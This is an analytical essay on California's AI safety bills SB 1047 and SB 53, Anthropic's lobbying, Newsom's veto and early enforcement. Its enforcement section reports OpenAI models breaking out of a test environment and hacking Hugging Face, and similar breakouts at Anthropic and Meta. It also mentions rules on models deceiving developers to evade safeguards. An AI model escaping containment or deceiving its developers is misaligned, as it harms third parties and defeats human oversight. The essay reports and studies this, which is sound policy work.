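The Attorney General would also have had more information than under a simple disclosure law. Each year the developer had to submit a statement, signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior, assessing the risk that following the SSP would not be enough to prevent critical harm. An auditor had to list any failures to comply. Employees could report a dangerous model even if their employer had broken no law. In the example, one of these would probably have revealed the missing test, though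 somebody in the Attorney General's office would still have had to recognise why it mattered.

If a developer wrote no SSP at all, Anthropic's proposal would have let the state act at once, because it listed failure to develop an SSP as grounds for pre-harm enforcement. (The letter didn't specify whether this meant a fine, a court order or both.) Under the final bill, the Attorney General could get a court order but no 10% penalty until the violation caused harm or imminent danger. The same seems to hold for a developer that lied about its SSP, although other state laws against false statements would still apply. If Anthropic expected fines in these cases, then legislators cut early fines further than it had asked, which weakens the case for blaming the loss of those fines on Anthropic alone.

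The final bill was tougher than Anthropic's version once harm had occurred, with two provisions that Anthropic's letter did not include. It allowed penalties for any violation that caused death, injury, or property damage, whereas Anthropic wanted liability to follow a catastrophe. It also let the Attorney General seek punitive damages under California's existing rules.

### Amodei's verdict

In his 21 August letter to Newsom, Amodei described the amended bill as "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". He wrote that it included many of Anthropic's amendments but left out many others. This is his own account, but it fits the texts.

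He listed three benefits. First, companies would have to adopt an SSP and be honest about it, which he called a major improvement with very little downside. Second, the clearer standard of care would make developers share responsibility for foreseeable misuse of their models. Third, the bill would push companies to spend more on the science of reducing risk, because courts would look at how well they had done it.

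Amodei also wrote that the details of an SSP would be up to each company. The final bill gave companies less freedom than that suggests. They could choose how to meet its requirements, but every SSP had to specify protections that would satisfy the developer's duty of reasonable care, identify a testing procedure, and describe the conditions for a full shutdown.

He worried mainly about what remained of pre-harm enforcement. He pointed out that the Attorney General could seek injunctions to enforce the entire bill before any harm occurred, and called this "a vector for overreach". He said the Attorney General "retains" this power, but by the committee's account of the June bill, it had become wider. The enforcement section changed again before July, however, and the state's Labor Commissioner also gained a right to sue.

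Amodei was also uneasy about audits. The Government Operations Agency would issue non-binding guidance to developers on their SSPs, but it would also set binding rules for the auditors who judged them. This could make the guidance compulsory in practice if, for instance, auditors marked down any SSP that departed from it and developers then followed it to get a clean report. As best he understood, the arrangement would not lead to unnecessary enforcement, but he found the wording ambiguous. Elsewhere in the same letter he named outside auditors as a good way to make regulation adaptable, so he was objecting to the state's hold over auditors rather than to audits themselves.

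The letter names three requests that legislators had refused:

- an end to customer checks by cloud providers, which Anthropic considered a duplicate of federal rules
- a longer deadline than 72 hours for reporting safety incidents
- narrower whistleblower protections.

In the July letter, Anthropic also asked legislators to delete the catch-all category in the definition of critical harm, which covers "other grave harms" as severe as the listed ones, but they kept it. Anthropic also wanted the definition to exclude American military and intelligence operations. The final bill included only an exemption where its requirements would strictly conflict with a federal contract. Anthropic got a compromise on contractors, who could use the developer's internal process for whistleblowers instead of setting up their own.

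Most of these refusals favoured safety advocates. Customer checks, for instance, might reveal a company secretly training a dangerous model. Cohen also counted optional audits among the failed requests, but the July letter does not contain that request. Its proposals would, however, have abolished the division that was to issue guidance for auditors.

Amodei concluded that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though he was not certain of this. He thought the burdens were probably manageable if the state showed restraint. He did not ask Newsom to sign the bill.

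### Tracing the amendments to their source

Legislators adopted many of the changes Anthropic requested, but they might have made some of them anyway. No public document settles which ones, though the evidence is stronger for some provisions than for others.

The clause about reasonable care matches Anthropic's proposals most closely. Anthropic proposed that "the quality of the company's SSP should be a factor" when a court decides whether a developer took reasonable care. The final bill requires courts to consider "the quality of a developer's safety and security protocol", along with how faithfully the developer followed it, how it compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously the developer investigated risks. This change very likely came from Anthropic's letter. For safety advocates, it is among the least harmful of the amendments, because it gives developers a reason to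 write better SSPs than their competitors. If the whole industry's SSPs are poor, an equally poor one would look normal, but the bill made all four factors "relevant but not conclusive".

The limit on penalties is the amendment that matters most for the dilution claim, and the evidence that Anthropic caused it is mixed. Anthropic asked for narrower pre-harm enforcement more insistently than for anything else, and got a good part of it three weeks later. But the June bill already made injunctions conditional on harm or an imminent risk or threat to public safety, and legislators appear to have moved their own limit from injunctions to penalties. Wiener had also told the committee in June that he would keep working on enforcement. Anthropic probably made the change more likely, but some narrowing of the penalties might well have happened anyway.

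Other explanations for the removal of the Frontier Model Division are at least as good as Anthropic's influence. Calvin attributed it to stakeholders who worried about "excessive institutional overhead", whereas Anthropic's main complaint was that the division would set standards in a field it didn't understand. The Assembly's appropriations committee, which sent the amended bill to the floor, examines what bills cost the state, and a new agency is an obvious cut. Anthropic did suggest that the Government Operations Agency take over the thresholds, and it did, but the division was already going to be part of that agency.

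The removal of the perjury provision is even weaker evidence of Anthropic's influence. Anthropic called criminal penalties inessential to the bill, while Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) linked the change to fears that officials might misuse such penalties. The change also had little practical effect because, as Calvin noted, existing law on false documents submitted to public agencies would still cover statements of compliance.

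The change to the timing of tests is more like the change to the reasonable care clause. Legislators required developers to record specific tests before release instead of before training. Calvin's reason was that it might not be possible to specify tests in advance, which was almost the same as Anthropic's reason. Legislators kept the requirement that the records be detailed enough for outsiders to replicate the tests, although Anthropic had also asked them to relax it.

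Neither Wiener, in his statement on the amendments, nor Calvin, in his overview, attributed specific changes to specific companies. According to Campus Technology, Wiener said the amendments had "addressed core concerns from industry leaders" but did not reflect every change that stakeholders had requested. He also mentioned the open-source community, meaning developers who release their models for anyone to download and modify. Calvin credited conversations with industry, academics and open-source developers. Both men wanted votes for the bill, so they had reason to present the amendments as a response to many people, and their accounts don't rule out that one company's letter had more influence than the other feedback.

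### Pressure from the bill's opponents

The bill also faced opponents who wanted it defeated, not just amended, including Meta and investors such as the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. OpenAI didn't publicly oppose the bill until after the August amendments, so its letter can't have prompted them, though the company may have objected privately before then.

Zoe Lofgren, who represented part of Silicon Valley and was the senior Democrat on the House science committee, had objected that the science of AI safety was still in its infancy. Anthropic relied on much the same premise in its July letter to argue for changing the bill, which Lofgren wanted to stop. At about the time of the amendments, she and seven other Democratic members of Congress from California asked Newsom to veto the bill if it reached him.

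Wiener therefore had good reason to soften the bill whatever Anthropic said. He had been doing so since at least June. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* reported that amendments that month eased the shutdown requirement for open-source models and clarified the civil penalty. On 19 July, four days before Anthropic sent its letter, the law firm Orrick (2024) warned readers that the bill might change again. Pluribus News' *AI ‘doomsday’ bill survives crucial Calif. test* described the August changes as "designed to calm industry critics". Those critics included far more companies than Anthropic.

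Unlike the other large developers, Anthropic offered to support the bill and listed the changes that would secure its support. A list of amendments gives a legislator more to negotiate over than a demand for a veto does. If Wiener wanted at least one leading developer on his side before the bill reached Newsom, Anthropic was the only realistic candidate. Most likely, the bill's opponents created the need for concessions, and Anthropic had a good deal of influence over which ones Wiener made. If so, the bill would still have become weaker without Anthropic's letter, but perhaps in different places, and it might have lacked the clause on the quality of SSPs.

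### How critics and supporters read the result

The Los Angeles Times reported that some people believed the amendments weakened the bill while making it more likely to pass the Assembly. There is better evidence that they weakened the bill than that they improved its chances. They removed early fines, the Frontier Model Division and the standard of reasonable assurance, each of which would have given the state some power or knowledge that the remaining provisions did not fully replace.

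Cohen objected partly to Anthropic's reasoning. He was appalled by its remark that honest sceptics could choose not to take precautions. He thought a safe Anthropic would solve nothing if other developers were careless. He based his criticism on Anthropic's letter, which is good evidence of what the company asked for but much weaker evidence of its effect on the bill. He still wanted the amended bill to pass and hoped Anthropic would support it.

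Some people who had doubted the bill liked it better after the August changes. Samuel Hammond, a think-tank fellow who had opposed the bill, praised the changes and called the amended version very reasonable. Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wrote that the changes went further towards meeting his two main concerns. These reactions support Anthropic's prediction in July that a narrower bill could win wider support, at least among people who had objected to specific provisions.

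The organised opposition hardly changed its position. CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, put the amended bill on its list of veto requests and claimed that developers would have to "guarantee that no critical harm will ever arise". The bill actually required reasonable care and banned only unreasonable risks. Since the complaint misdescribed the bill, more amendments like these would probably not have satisfied CalChamber. KQED's *Pelosi Blasts California AI Bill Heading to Newsom’s Desk as ‘Ill-Informed’* reports that Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, still objected after the Assembly vote. The state Senate had passed the original bill by 32 votes to 1, but nine members voted against the amended one. Lobbying had intensified between the two votes, so this doesn't show that the amendments lost the bill any votes, but the count doesn't show the broader support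 that Anthropic had hoped for either.

Wiener never conceded that the bill had lost its point. A press release from his office after the Assembly vote called it "a light touch, commonsense measure" that put into law what the largest AI companies had already promised to do. Calvin also insisted that it had been light-touch from the beginning. People trying to get a bill past a hesitant governor would say this about almost any version, but it still counts somewhat against the view that one company turned a severe law into a mild one.

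The best evidence Anthropic's defenders have that it helped is Amodei's August letter. In it, the head of a leading AI developer told Newsom that companies like his could comply and that the bill was probably worth having. No other large AI company had offered to support the bill on any terms. A critic can answer that Anthropic used its bargaining power to ask for less regulation and then gave little in return. In July it had promised support only if legislators made all of its changes, and said it "may or may not" support a bill with some of them. Legislators made about half, and Amodei gave Newsom a hedged assessment when an endorsement might have carried more weight.

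## What SB 53 kept, dropped and added

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and signed its successor, SB 53, exactly a year later. SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It kept SB 1047's central requirement that large developers write, publish and follow a plan for preventing catastrophes, but dropped most of the provisions that would have let the state or the courts decide whether the plan was good enough. Critics of Anthropic point to SB 53 as the weaker law that followed the company's July 2024 requests, and it does include many of them. But it omits the one Anthropic had called the core of its proposal, liability for developers whose poor plans contribute to a catastrophe.

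### Who is covered and what they must do

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to companies that train a "frontier model", meaning one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A company that also has more than $500 million in yearly revenue is a "large frontier developer" and has many more duties than a smaller one. The San Francisco Public Press counted five companies the law would cover: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI.

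A large developer must publish a frontier AI framework that describes its approach to ten matters. These include how it decides which abilities would make a model dangerous, what it does about a model that has them, how it uses outside evaluators, and how it protects unreleased models from theft. The framework must also cover models the company uses only internally. The law doesn't prescribe an approach to any of these matters. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) wrote in its September analysis of the bill that developers simply have to explain "whether and how" they deal with catastrophic risks.

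A large developer must publish a transparency report with each new model, summarising its risk assessments, their results and the role outside evaluators played. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of risks from its internal use of models.

"Catastrophic risk" has a narrow meaning. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must do one of three things:

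- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- escape the control of its developer or user.

A model that helps a human hacker shut down a power grid doesn't clearly qualify, because the clause on cyberattacks covers only attacks the model conducts without meaningful oversight.

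Developers of any size must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. Incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, a loss of control that kills or injures someone, and the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) if death or injury results. The only kind of incident that requires no harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around safeguards, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

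The whistleblower provisions protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of such incidents. These employees may tell the Attorney General, federal authorities or their superiors about a violation of the law, or about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also give them an anonymous internal channel for reports. If an employee shows that their report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

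Only the Attorney General can seek fines for breaches of the publishing and reporting duties, and the maximum is $1 million per violation. A large developer can face a fine if it fails to publish a required document, fails to report an incident, makes a materially false statement or doesn't follow its own framework. The penalty clause mentions only large developers, so a smaller developer that hides an incident breaks the law but apparently owes no fine.

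### The differences from SB 1047

The table compares the amended SB 1047, Anthropic's 2024 requests and the law that California now has.

| Provision | SB 1047 as passed | Anthropic's request, July 2024 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Publish and follow an SSP that meets a duty of reasonable care | Publish an SSP; the developer decides what is in it | Publish and follow a framework; the developer decides what is in it |
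| Liability for harm | Courts weigh the quality of the SSP | Courts weigh the quality of the SSP after a catastrophe | Nothing added |
| State action before harm | Court orders for any violation; penalties only for an imminent risk or threat | Only over a missing or unimplemented SSP, false statements, or an imminent catastrophic risk | Fines over a missing or broken framework, false statements or unreported incidents |
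| Regulator | New Board of Frontier Models, housed within an existing agency; together they update thresholds and set audit rules | No new regulator; existing agency may raise thresholds | No new regulator; Department of Technology recommends new definitions to legislators |
| Independent audits | Yearly from 2026 | No request | None |
| Incident deadline | 72 hours | 15 days | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
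| Whistleblowers | Broad protection; covers contractors | Only reports of false statements or breaches of the SSP; no duties for contractors | Reports of violations or serious danger; safety staff only; no contractors |
| Customer checks by cloud providers | Required | Remove | None |

SB 53 also omits SB 1047's requirement that developers be able to shut a model down and its ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

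If a developer's plan included no test of whether its model could help someone make a nerve agent, SB 1047 as passed would have let the Attorney General ask a court to order the test before anyone was hurt. SB 53 gives the Attorney General no power to object to the omission if the published framework discloses it.

SB 53 is in one way stricter than SB 1047 if a developer promises the test in its framework and then skips it. The Attorney General can seek a fine immediately, whereas SB 1047 as passed allowed no penalty until the violation caused harm or imminent danger. The developer can be fined even if it never lied about the test, so SB 53 goes slightly further than a pure transparency law. But the fine is small for the five covered companies, whose combined value the San Francisco Public Press put at nearly $5.7 trillion. SB 1047's maximum penalty grew with the cost of training the model.

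The same newspaper divided the $1 million maximum by 50 victims and got $20,000 per life. It misread the law, because the fine is for breaking SB 53's rules and doesn't depend on how many people die. A developer that honestly published a weak plan, followed it and reported the resulting disaster on time would owe no fine. Victims could still sue for ordinary negligence, since SB 53 leaves existing rights and remedies intact.

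The published frameworks might help a victim in such a lawsuit. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* suggested that they would give judges and juries a record of what counts as reasonable care in the industry. A victim's lawyer could, for example, point to four competitors that tested for nerve agents. But SB 1047 would have told courts to consider the quality of the developer's plan, while under SB 53 the lawyer has to persuade the judge that the plan's quality matters. The record could also protect a careless developer if its competitors' plans were just as weak.

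The confidential summaries of internal risks are probably SB 53's most useful addition. A company may use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it, and a public report published at release comes too late to reveal what happened in those months. The Office of Emergency Services must also let the public report incidents, though it doesn't have to review those reports. From January 2027, it must publish yearly anonymised figures on the incidents it has reviewed.

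### The drafts of 2025

Wiener introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). At first the bill protected whistleblowers and planned CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups, and contained little that a large developer would object to. The Senate passed it by 37 votes to 0 on 28 May, according to a California Legislature floor analysis. The bill didn't yet require safety plans, so the vote isn't evidence of what senators thought of making them compulsory.

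Wiener was waiting for the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which Newsom had set up after vetoing SB 1047. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had opposed the bill, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Chayes of UC Berkeley. Their final report, published on 17 June 2025, did not endorse any particular bill. It recommended a "trust, but verify" approach in which developers would disclose what they know about risks, report incidents and protect whistleblowers, and outsiders would check their claims.

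Transformer wrote that these recommendations mostly mirrored the policies Newsom had vetoed, but noted that the report did not seriously discuss legal liability. That omission probably explains the gap on liability in SB 53 better than anything Anthropic did. Wiener was writing for a governor who had rejected one bill and then commissioned a report on what should replace it. Liability had been among the most controversial parts of SB 1047, and the report gave him no support for trying again.

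Three weeks after the report came out, Senator Scott Wiener expanded SB 53. His announcement, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, said the largest companies would have to publish their safety plans and risk evaluations, and report critical incidents within 15 days. It presented these duties as a way to make companies' voluntary promises compulsory.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) then made the bill stricter, proposing in its July analysis two provisions that did not survive. The first was yearly independent audits of whether developers followed their own plans, starting in 2030 so that enough auditors would exist by then. The second would have required developers to disclose whether they could shut down a model, but not to have that ability.

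According to the San Francisco Public Press, the bill was at its strongest when it went to the Assembly's appropriations committee in July. It came out on 29 August with an amendment that weakened it, and on 5 September dozens more changes followed. The committee's September analysis lists what legislators had cut or narrowed by then:

- They removed the independent audits.
- They reduced the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million.
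- They raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million.
- They took whistleblower protection away from contractors, who include some of the outside experts who test models.
- They replaced the Attorney General's power to update who the law covers with yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology.
- They made developers' assessments of internal risks confidential.
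- They excused false statements that a company had made in good faith and with good reason.

They also narrowed the list of reportable incidents. In July, the bill would have required developers to report any theft of a model's weights, but after 5 September it required a report only if someone died or was injured. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, explained that theft matters even before anyone is hurt because whoever fully controls a model can train its safeguards away. A thief could use the model for months before an injury made the theft reportable.

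One change broadened the bill's scope. The July version defined a catastrophe as the death or serious injury of more than 100 people, and the final law lowered that number to 50. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the privacy committee, had questioned the higher number in a hearing.

Removing the audit requirement did the most damage to the working group's plan. Transformer called the remaining bill more "trust" than "verify", because the state would now depend on someone inside a company to reveal that it had broken its promises. But the requirement would not have taken effect before 2030, so removing it has made no practical difference yet.

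### How much the matches prove

SB 53 does much of what Anthropic requested in its July 2024 letter. Developers must publish a plan, but they choose its contents. The state can punish them for lying about it or failing to implement it, and no new agency supervises them. Cloud providers don't have to check their customers, contractors have no whistleblower duties, and the definition of catastrophic risk has no catch-all category and excludes lawful activity by the federal government. Legislators had refused several of these requests in 2024.

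The 15-day incident deadline is the most suggestive match between the letter and SB 53, because the number is specific and somewhat arbitrary. It was in the bill from the July 2025 draft onwards and may well have come from the letter. The other matches are much more general, and a legislator who wanted a less demanding bill could have reached them without reading the letter.

SB 53 also matches some requests from Anthropic's opponents, so its resemblance to what Anthropic asked for doesn't prove that Anthropic influenced it. In August 2025 OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant with California's rules if they followed a comparable federal or European arrangement. SB 53 contains a limited version of this provision, allowing the Office of Emergency Services to accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on incident reporting. In September the California Chamber of Commerce,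 TechNet and another trade association thanked Wiener for requiring less detail in frameworks and transparency reports, though they still wanted further changes. Several organisations were asking for less regulation, so it isn't surprising that the bill resembles what each of them asked for.

Parts of SB 53 also go against Anthropic's letter. Anthropic wanted to protect only whistleblowers who reported false statements or breaches of the plan. SB 53 also protects safety employees who think the plan itself is dangerously weak and report it, if the danger is specific and substantial. Anthropic also wanted the state to be able to act against imminent catastrophic risks, but SB 53 only requires developers to report certain incidents quickly.

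The lack of a liability clause in SB 53 is the fact hardest to reconcile with the claim that Anthropic dictated the law. In 2024 the company proposed that developers face liability after a catastrophe in exchange for less enforcement before one. In 2025 developers got most of the reduction in enforcement without the liability. This was better for them commercially than Anthropic's proposal, but further from what Amodei had told Newsom a good law needed.

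### Anthropic's proposal and endorsement

In July 2025, around the time Wiener expanded his bill, Anthropic published its own proposal for a transparency law. The proposal would have required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, and would have forbidden them from lying about whether they followed the framework. The July version of SB 53 included all of these requirements and added others. The two texts appeared so close together, and both followed the working group's report, that they are not good evidence of who influenced whom. Anthropic had also published a response to the working group's draft report, so some of its influence may have come through that response.

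On 8 September, three days after the last big round of cuts, Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill. It argued that without SB 53, competition could push companies to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. The law would let them compete while making disclosure "mandatory, not optional". It called the bill a strong foundation and named three gaps:

1. The threshold of 10^26 operations might miss some powerful models.
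2. Developers should have to give more detail about their tests, evaluations and safeguards.
3. Regulators should be able to update the rules as the technology changes.

Two of these gaps match provisions that legislators had just removed. The July draft had required developers to describe their plans "in specific detail" and had let the Attorney General update the definition of a large developer by regulation. It would be odd for Anthropic to lobby privately for those cuts and then publicly ask for similar provisions a few days later. This is modest evidence that the pressure for the cuts came from elsewhere. The September analysis supports this: it states that legislators narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns", and Anthropic was not among the opponents.

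But the endorsement also gives critics some support, because its list of future improvements to SB 53 doesn't mention liability or independent audits. A year earlier, Amodei had called "harder incentives", possibly including liability, an essential part of any framework. SB 53 fines developers for breaking their plans but gives them no incentive to write good ones. Anthropic could reply that the last week of a legislative session is a bad time to ask for a controversial clause, and that it had promised to build on the bill later. That would explain why it supported the bill as it stood, but not really why it left liability off the list.

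Anthropic also praised SB 53 for avoiding "the prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts". Yet in his August 2024 letter, Amodei had cautiously favoured the amended SB 1047 and said that it left the details of a safety plan to each company. The 2025 endorsement makes Anthropic's opinion of SB 1047 seem much lower than it was. This is some of the better evidence in Anthropic's public statements for the claim that the company helped to lower expectations, although legislators had already settled on a disclosure bill by then.

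Little is known about what Anthropic did in private. Erik Mebust, Wiener's communications director, told the San Francisco Public Press that the company had provided "technical assistance" and that Wiener had held discussions with TechNet. He said the late changes came out of talks involving the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. When the newspaper asked who was behind individual edits, Wiener's office said it couldn't answer. "Technical assistance" could mean anything from correcting a definition to drafting a clause, so Mebust's statement shows that Anthropic had access but doesn't connect the company with any particular cut.

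### A plan that the developer may rewrite

SB 53 makes a developer's promises binding only while they remain in its framework. The developer may change the framework at any time. If the change is material, the developer must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law sets no test for the justification, and the state can't reject it. On this wording, a developer could apparently drop a safeguard, release a model without it and publish the change a few weeks later.

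In February 2026, Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors. The revision came less than two months after SB 53 took effect, and nothing in SB 53 prevented it.

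The old pledge may never have been legally binding, because SB 53 requires a company to follow only its published frontier AI framework, and the company can keep other promises in a separate voluntary policy. If the pledge was in the framework, Anthropic could remove it by publishing the change and a reason; otherwise, it didn't have to do even that. Either way, SB 53 would still forbid the company to mislead the public about how it manages catastrophic risk.

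When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it warned that competition might lead companies to weaken their safety programmes, and offered the bill as a remedy. Five months later, with the law in force, it weakened one of its own best-known commitments for competitive reasons. Anthropic's defenders can point out that it announced the change, which is what a transparency law is for, so customers, employees and legislators could judge it for themselves. But a law with a minimum standard of safety could have limited how far any company weakened its commitments.

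There is also a safety argument for letting companies revise their promises. If they could never withdraw one, they would make fewer and would be stuck with tests that no longer worked. A law could allow revisions but require an auditor or a regulator to approve major ones, but SB 53 requires no such approval.

### Enforcement since January 2026

The first public allegation came within weeks, in February 2026, when the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 with the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that OpenAI had rated the model a "high" cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's published framework required safeguards to stop such models from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and the Midas Project said the company had not put these safeguards in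 place.

OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and it believed this model could not. It conceded that its framework was ambiguous on the point. Nathan Calvin, who had worked on SB 1047 and was by then at Encode, read the documents and found no ambiguity. The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, and no fine under SB 53 is publicly known.

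The dispute suggests that letting companies write the rules that bind them may reward vagueness, because it is harder to prove that a company broke a loosely worded framework than a precise one. The Attorney General does have one advantage in such cases, since SB 53's good-faith exception covers false statements but not failures to follow the framework. OpenAI's sincere belief in its own reading would therefore not be a complete defence if a court read the framework differently. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, thought a violation would be "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is".

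A much more serious case followed in July 2026, when OpenAI models broke out of a testing environment, connected to the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, citing Politico, reported that the incident fell outside SB 53's rules on disclosure and enforcement. OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily. Anthropic and Meta soon disclosed similar breakouts, which didn't trigger the law either.

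The 2025 cuts may have affected whether SB 53 covered the hack. The July draft would have required companies to report a loss of control that damaged "rights in money or property", but the final law requires a report only if the loss of control kills or injures someone. An attack on another company's computers would have fitted the earlier wording much more easily. Pho (2026) noted in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 and signed a narrower law that did not cover the hack, which Wiener called a mistake. No public evidence shows that Anthropic asked for the narrower definition.

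OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, asked California in August 2026 to strengthen it. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quoted OpenAI's proposal to require companies to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past a third party's security. One expert told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI might also be hoping to hinder its competitors and repair its image after the hack. People have suspected the same of Anthropic's support for regulation, and the suspicion is equally hard to prove in either case.

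California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation into OpenAI in September and served the company with a subpoena on 1 October, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He sued on 16 November. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reported that his office accused OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and violating a law against unfair or fraudulent business practices by testing models it knew to be dangerous without adequate safeguards or monitoring.

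Those are general laws that long predate SB 53. If the court accepts Bonta's argument, California already has some power to punish a developer for poor precautions, and the gaps in SB 53 matter less than critics fear. But Bonta sued only after the models had attacked another company. The case won't settle whether he could have acted a month earlier, when the testing environment was just as flawed but nobody outside OpenAI had been harmed.

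## Whether a weaker law that passes is better than a stronger one that fails

People who defend SB 53 can accept most criticisms of its contents and still think Anthropic was right to support it, because a bill protects nobody if the governor vetoes it. If SB 1047 never had a realistic chance of becoming law, SB 53 should be compared with no law at all, and even a modest duty to publish and follow a safety plan is better than that. Legislators can also strengthen the law later, once the state has some experience enforcing it and companies are used to complying.

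Amodei made part of this argument a month before the veto, in Anthropic's August 2024 letter to Newsom. He wrote that SB 1047 had attracted so much opposition partly because its proponents had paid too little attention, until very late, to burdens that did nothing to reduce risk. After SB 53 became law, Wiener said on *Scaling Laws*, a podcast on AI policy, that SB 1047 had been a liability law, that this "didn't fly", and that SB 53 was therefore a transparency law (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener, 2025).

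Dean Ball, an AI policy writer who had opposed SB 1047, also favoured a narrower law. The day after the veto, in Hyperdimensional's *What Comes After SB 1047?*, he called Newsom wise to reject a bill that tried to do so much at once. He suggested splitting it into smaller pieces, such as audits, whistleblower protection and transparency, and expected that a serious effort on any one of them would produce something sensible. In September 2025, after a spell as a White House adviser, he told Transformer that SB 53 would not settle most people's worries about AI but could still be worth doing. Ball's support suggests that a narrower bill can win over a critic. But he disliked the stronger bill anyway, so he gave up nothing by settling for the weaker one. Safety advocates who wanted SB 1047 need more persuading, and for them the argument has four premises:

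1. SB 1047 could not have become law.
2. SB 53 could, because it was weaker.
3. SB 53 does real good.
4. Passing SB 53 does not make a stronger law less likely.

The claim that SB 53 does real good is the least controversial of the four premises, since the law at least makes large developers keep their published promises or change them in public. Critics mostly dispute how much good it does. The other three premises depend on politics.

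### Newsom's reasons for the veto

In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom made three main objections to the bill. The most prominent was that it covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill would apply strict standards to a large model even when it was doing something basic, without considering whether a system made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. Finally, he wanted rules based on an empirical analysis of where AI systems and their capabilities were heading.

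None of these reasons concerns a provision that Anthropic disputed. Newsom did not object to court orders before harm, audits, the whistleblower provisions, the deadline for reporting incidents, or liability. He mentioned the Board of Frontier Models and the duties of companies that supply computing power only when summarising the bill. On enforcement he sounded closer to Anthropic's critics, calling for "proactive guardrails" and severe, enforceable consequences for bad actors.

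His complaint about model size concerned a feature that Anthropic liked. The company had kept the $100 million threshold in its July proposal, and Amodei noted with approval in his August letter that the bill would largely exempt smaller developers. Anthropic's amendments would not have met this objection even if legislators had adopted all of them.

Newsom's reasoning overlapped somewhat with Anthropic's at a more general level. He called AI a technology "still in its infancy" and wrote that regulation had to adapt because methods of preventing catastrophes were changing quickly. Anthropic had told him much the same, but so had many of the bill's opponents, and Amodei had concluded from this argument that the amended bill was probably worth having.

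When Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he objected to its focus on the largest models. Yet in 2025 he signed SB 53, which also focuses on the largest models and companies, and whose requirements depend no more on how people use a model than SB 1047's did. He may have changed his mind, but more likely the objection was never decisive.

### Other explanations of the veto

Supporters of SB 1047 suspected this at once. Mowshowitz, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, argued that a more comprehensive bill would have been more likely to meet a veto. He thought Newsom had acted out of worry about the effect on industry, pressure from lobbyists, presidential ambitions, or some combination of these. He also quoted the safety researcher Michael Cohen, who had reviewed the August amendments and pointed out that Newsom could have told Wiener's office at any time that the bill didn't go far enough. According to KQED's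 *California Blinks*, Wiener said the governor's office had not engaged with his while the bill was going through the Legislature. These critics were disappointed and had no reason to be generous to Newsom, but SB 53 has made their reading look more plausible.

Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, which relies on anonymous supporters of the bill, includes a kinder interpretation of Newsom's veto: he may have wanted to regulate the companies that apply AI to particular tasks and leave developers alone. The article objects that this would do nothing about a terrorist who adapts a model, since terrorists don't comply with California's regulations. The interpretation fits the veto message quite well, but Newsom later signed a law that regulates developers.

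Newsom's remarks before the veto are probably a better guide to his thinking. At a Salesforce conference that September, he said the bill could "have a chilling effect on the industry", CBS News reported. The Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024) quoted him at the same event as wanting to "maintain our dominance", though he also said he felt a responsibility to address some of the more extreme concerns about AI.

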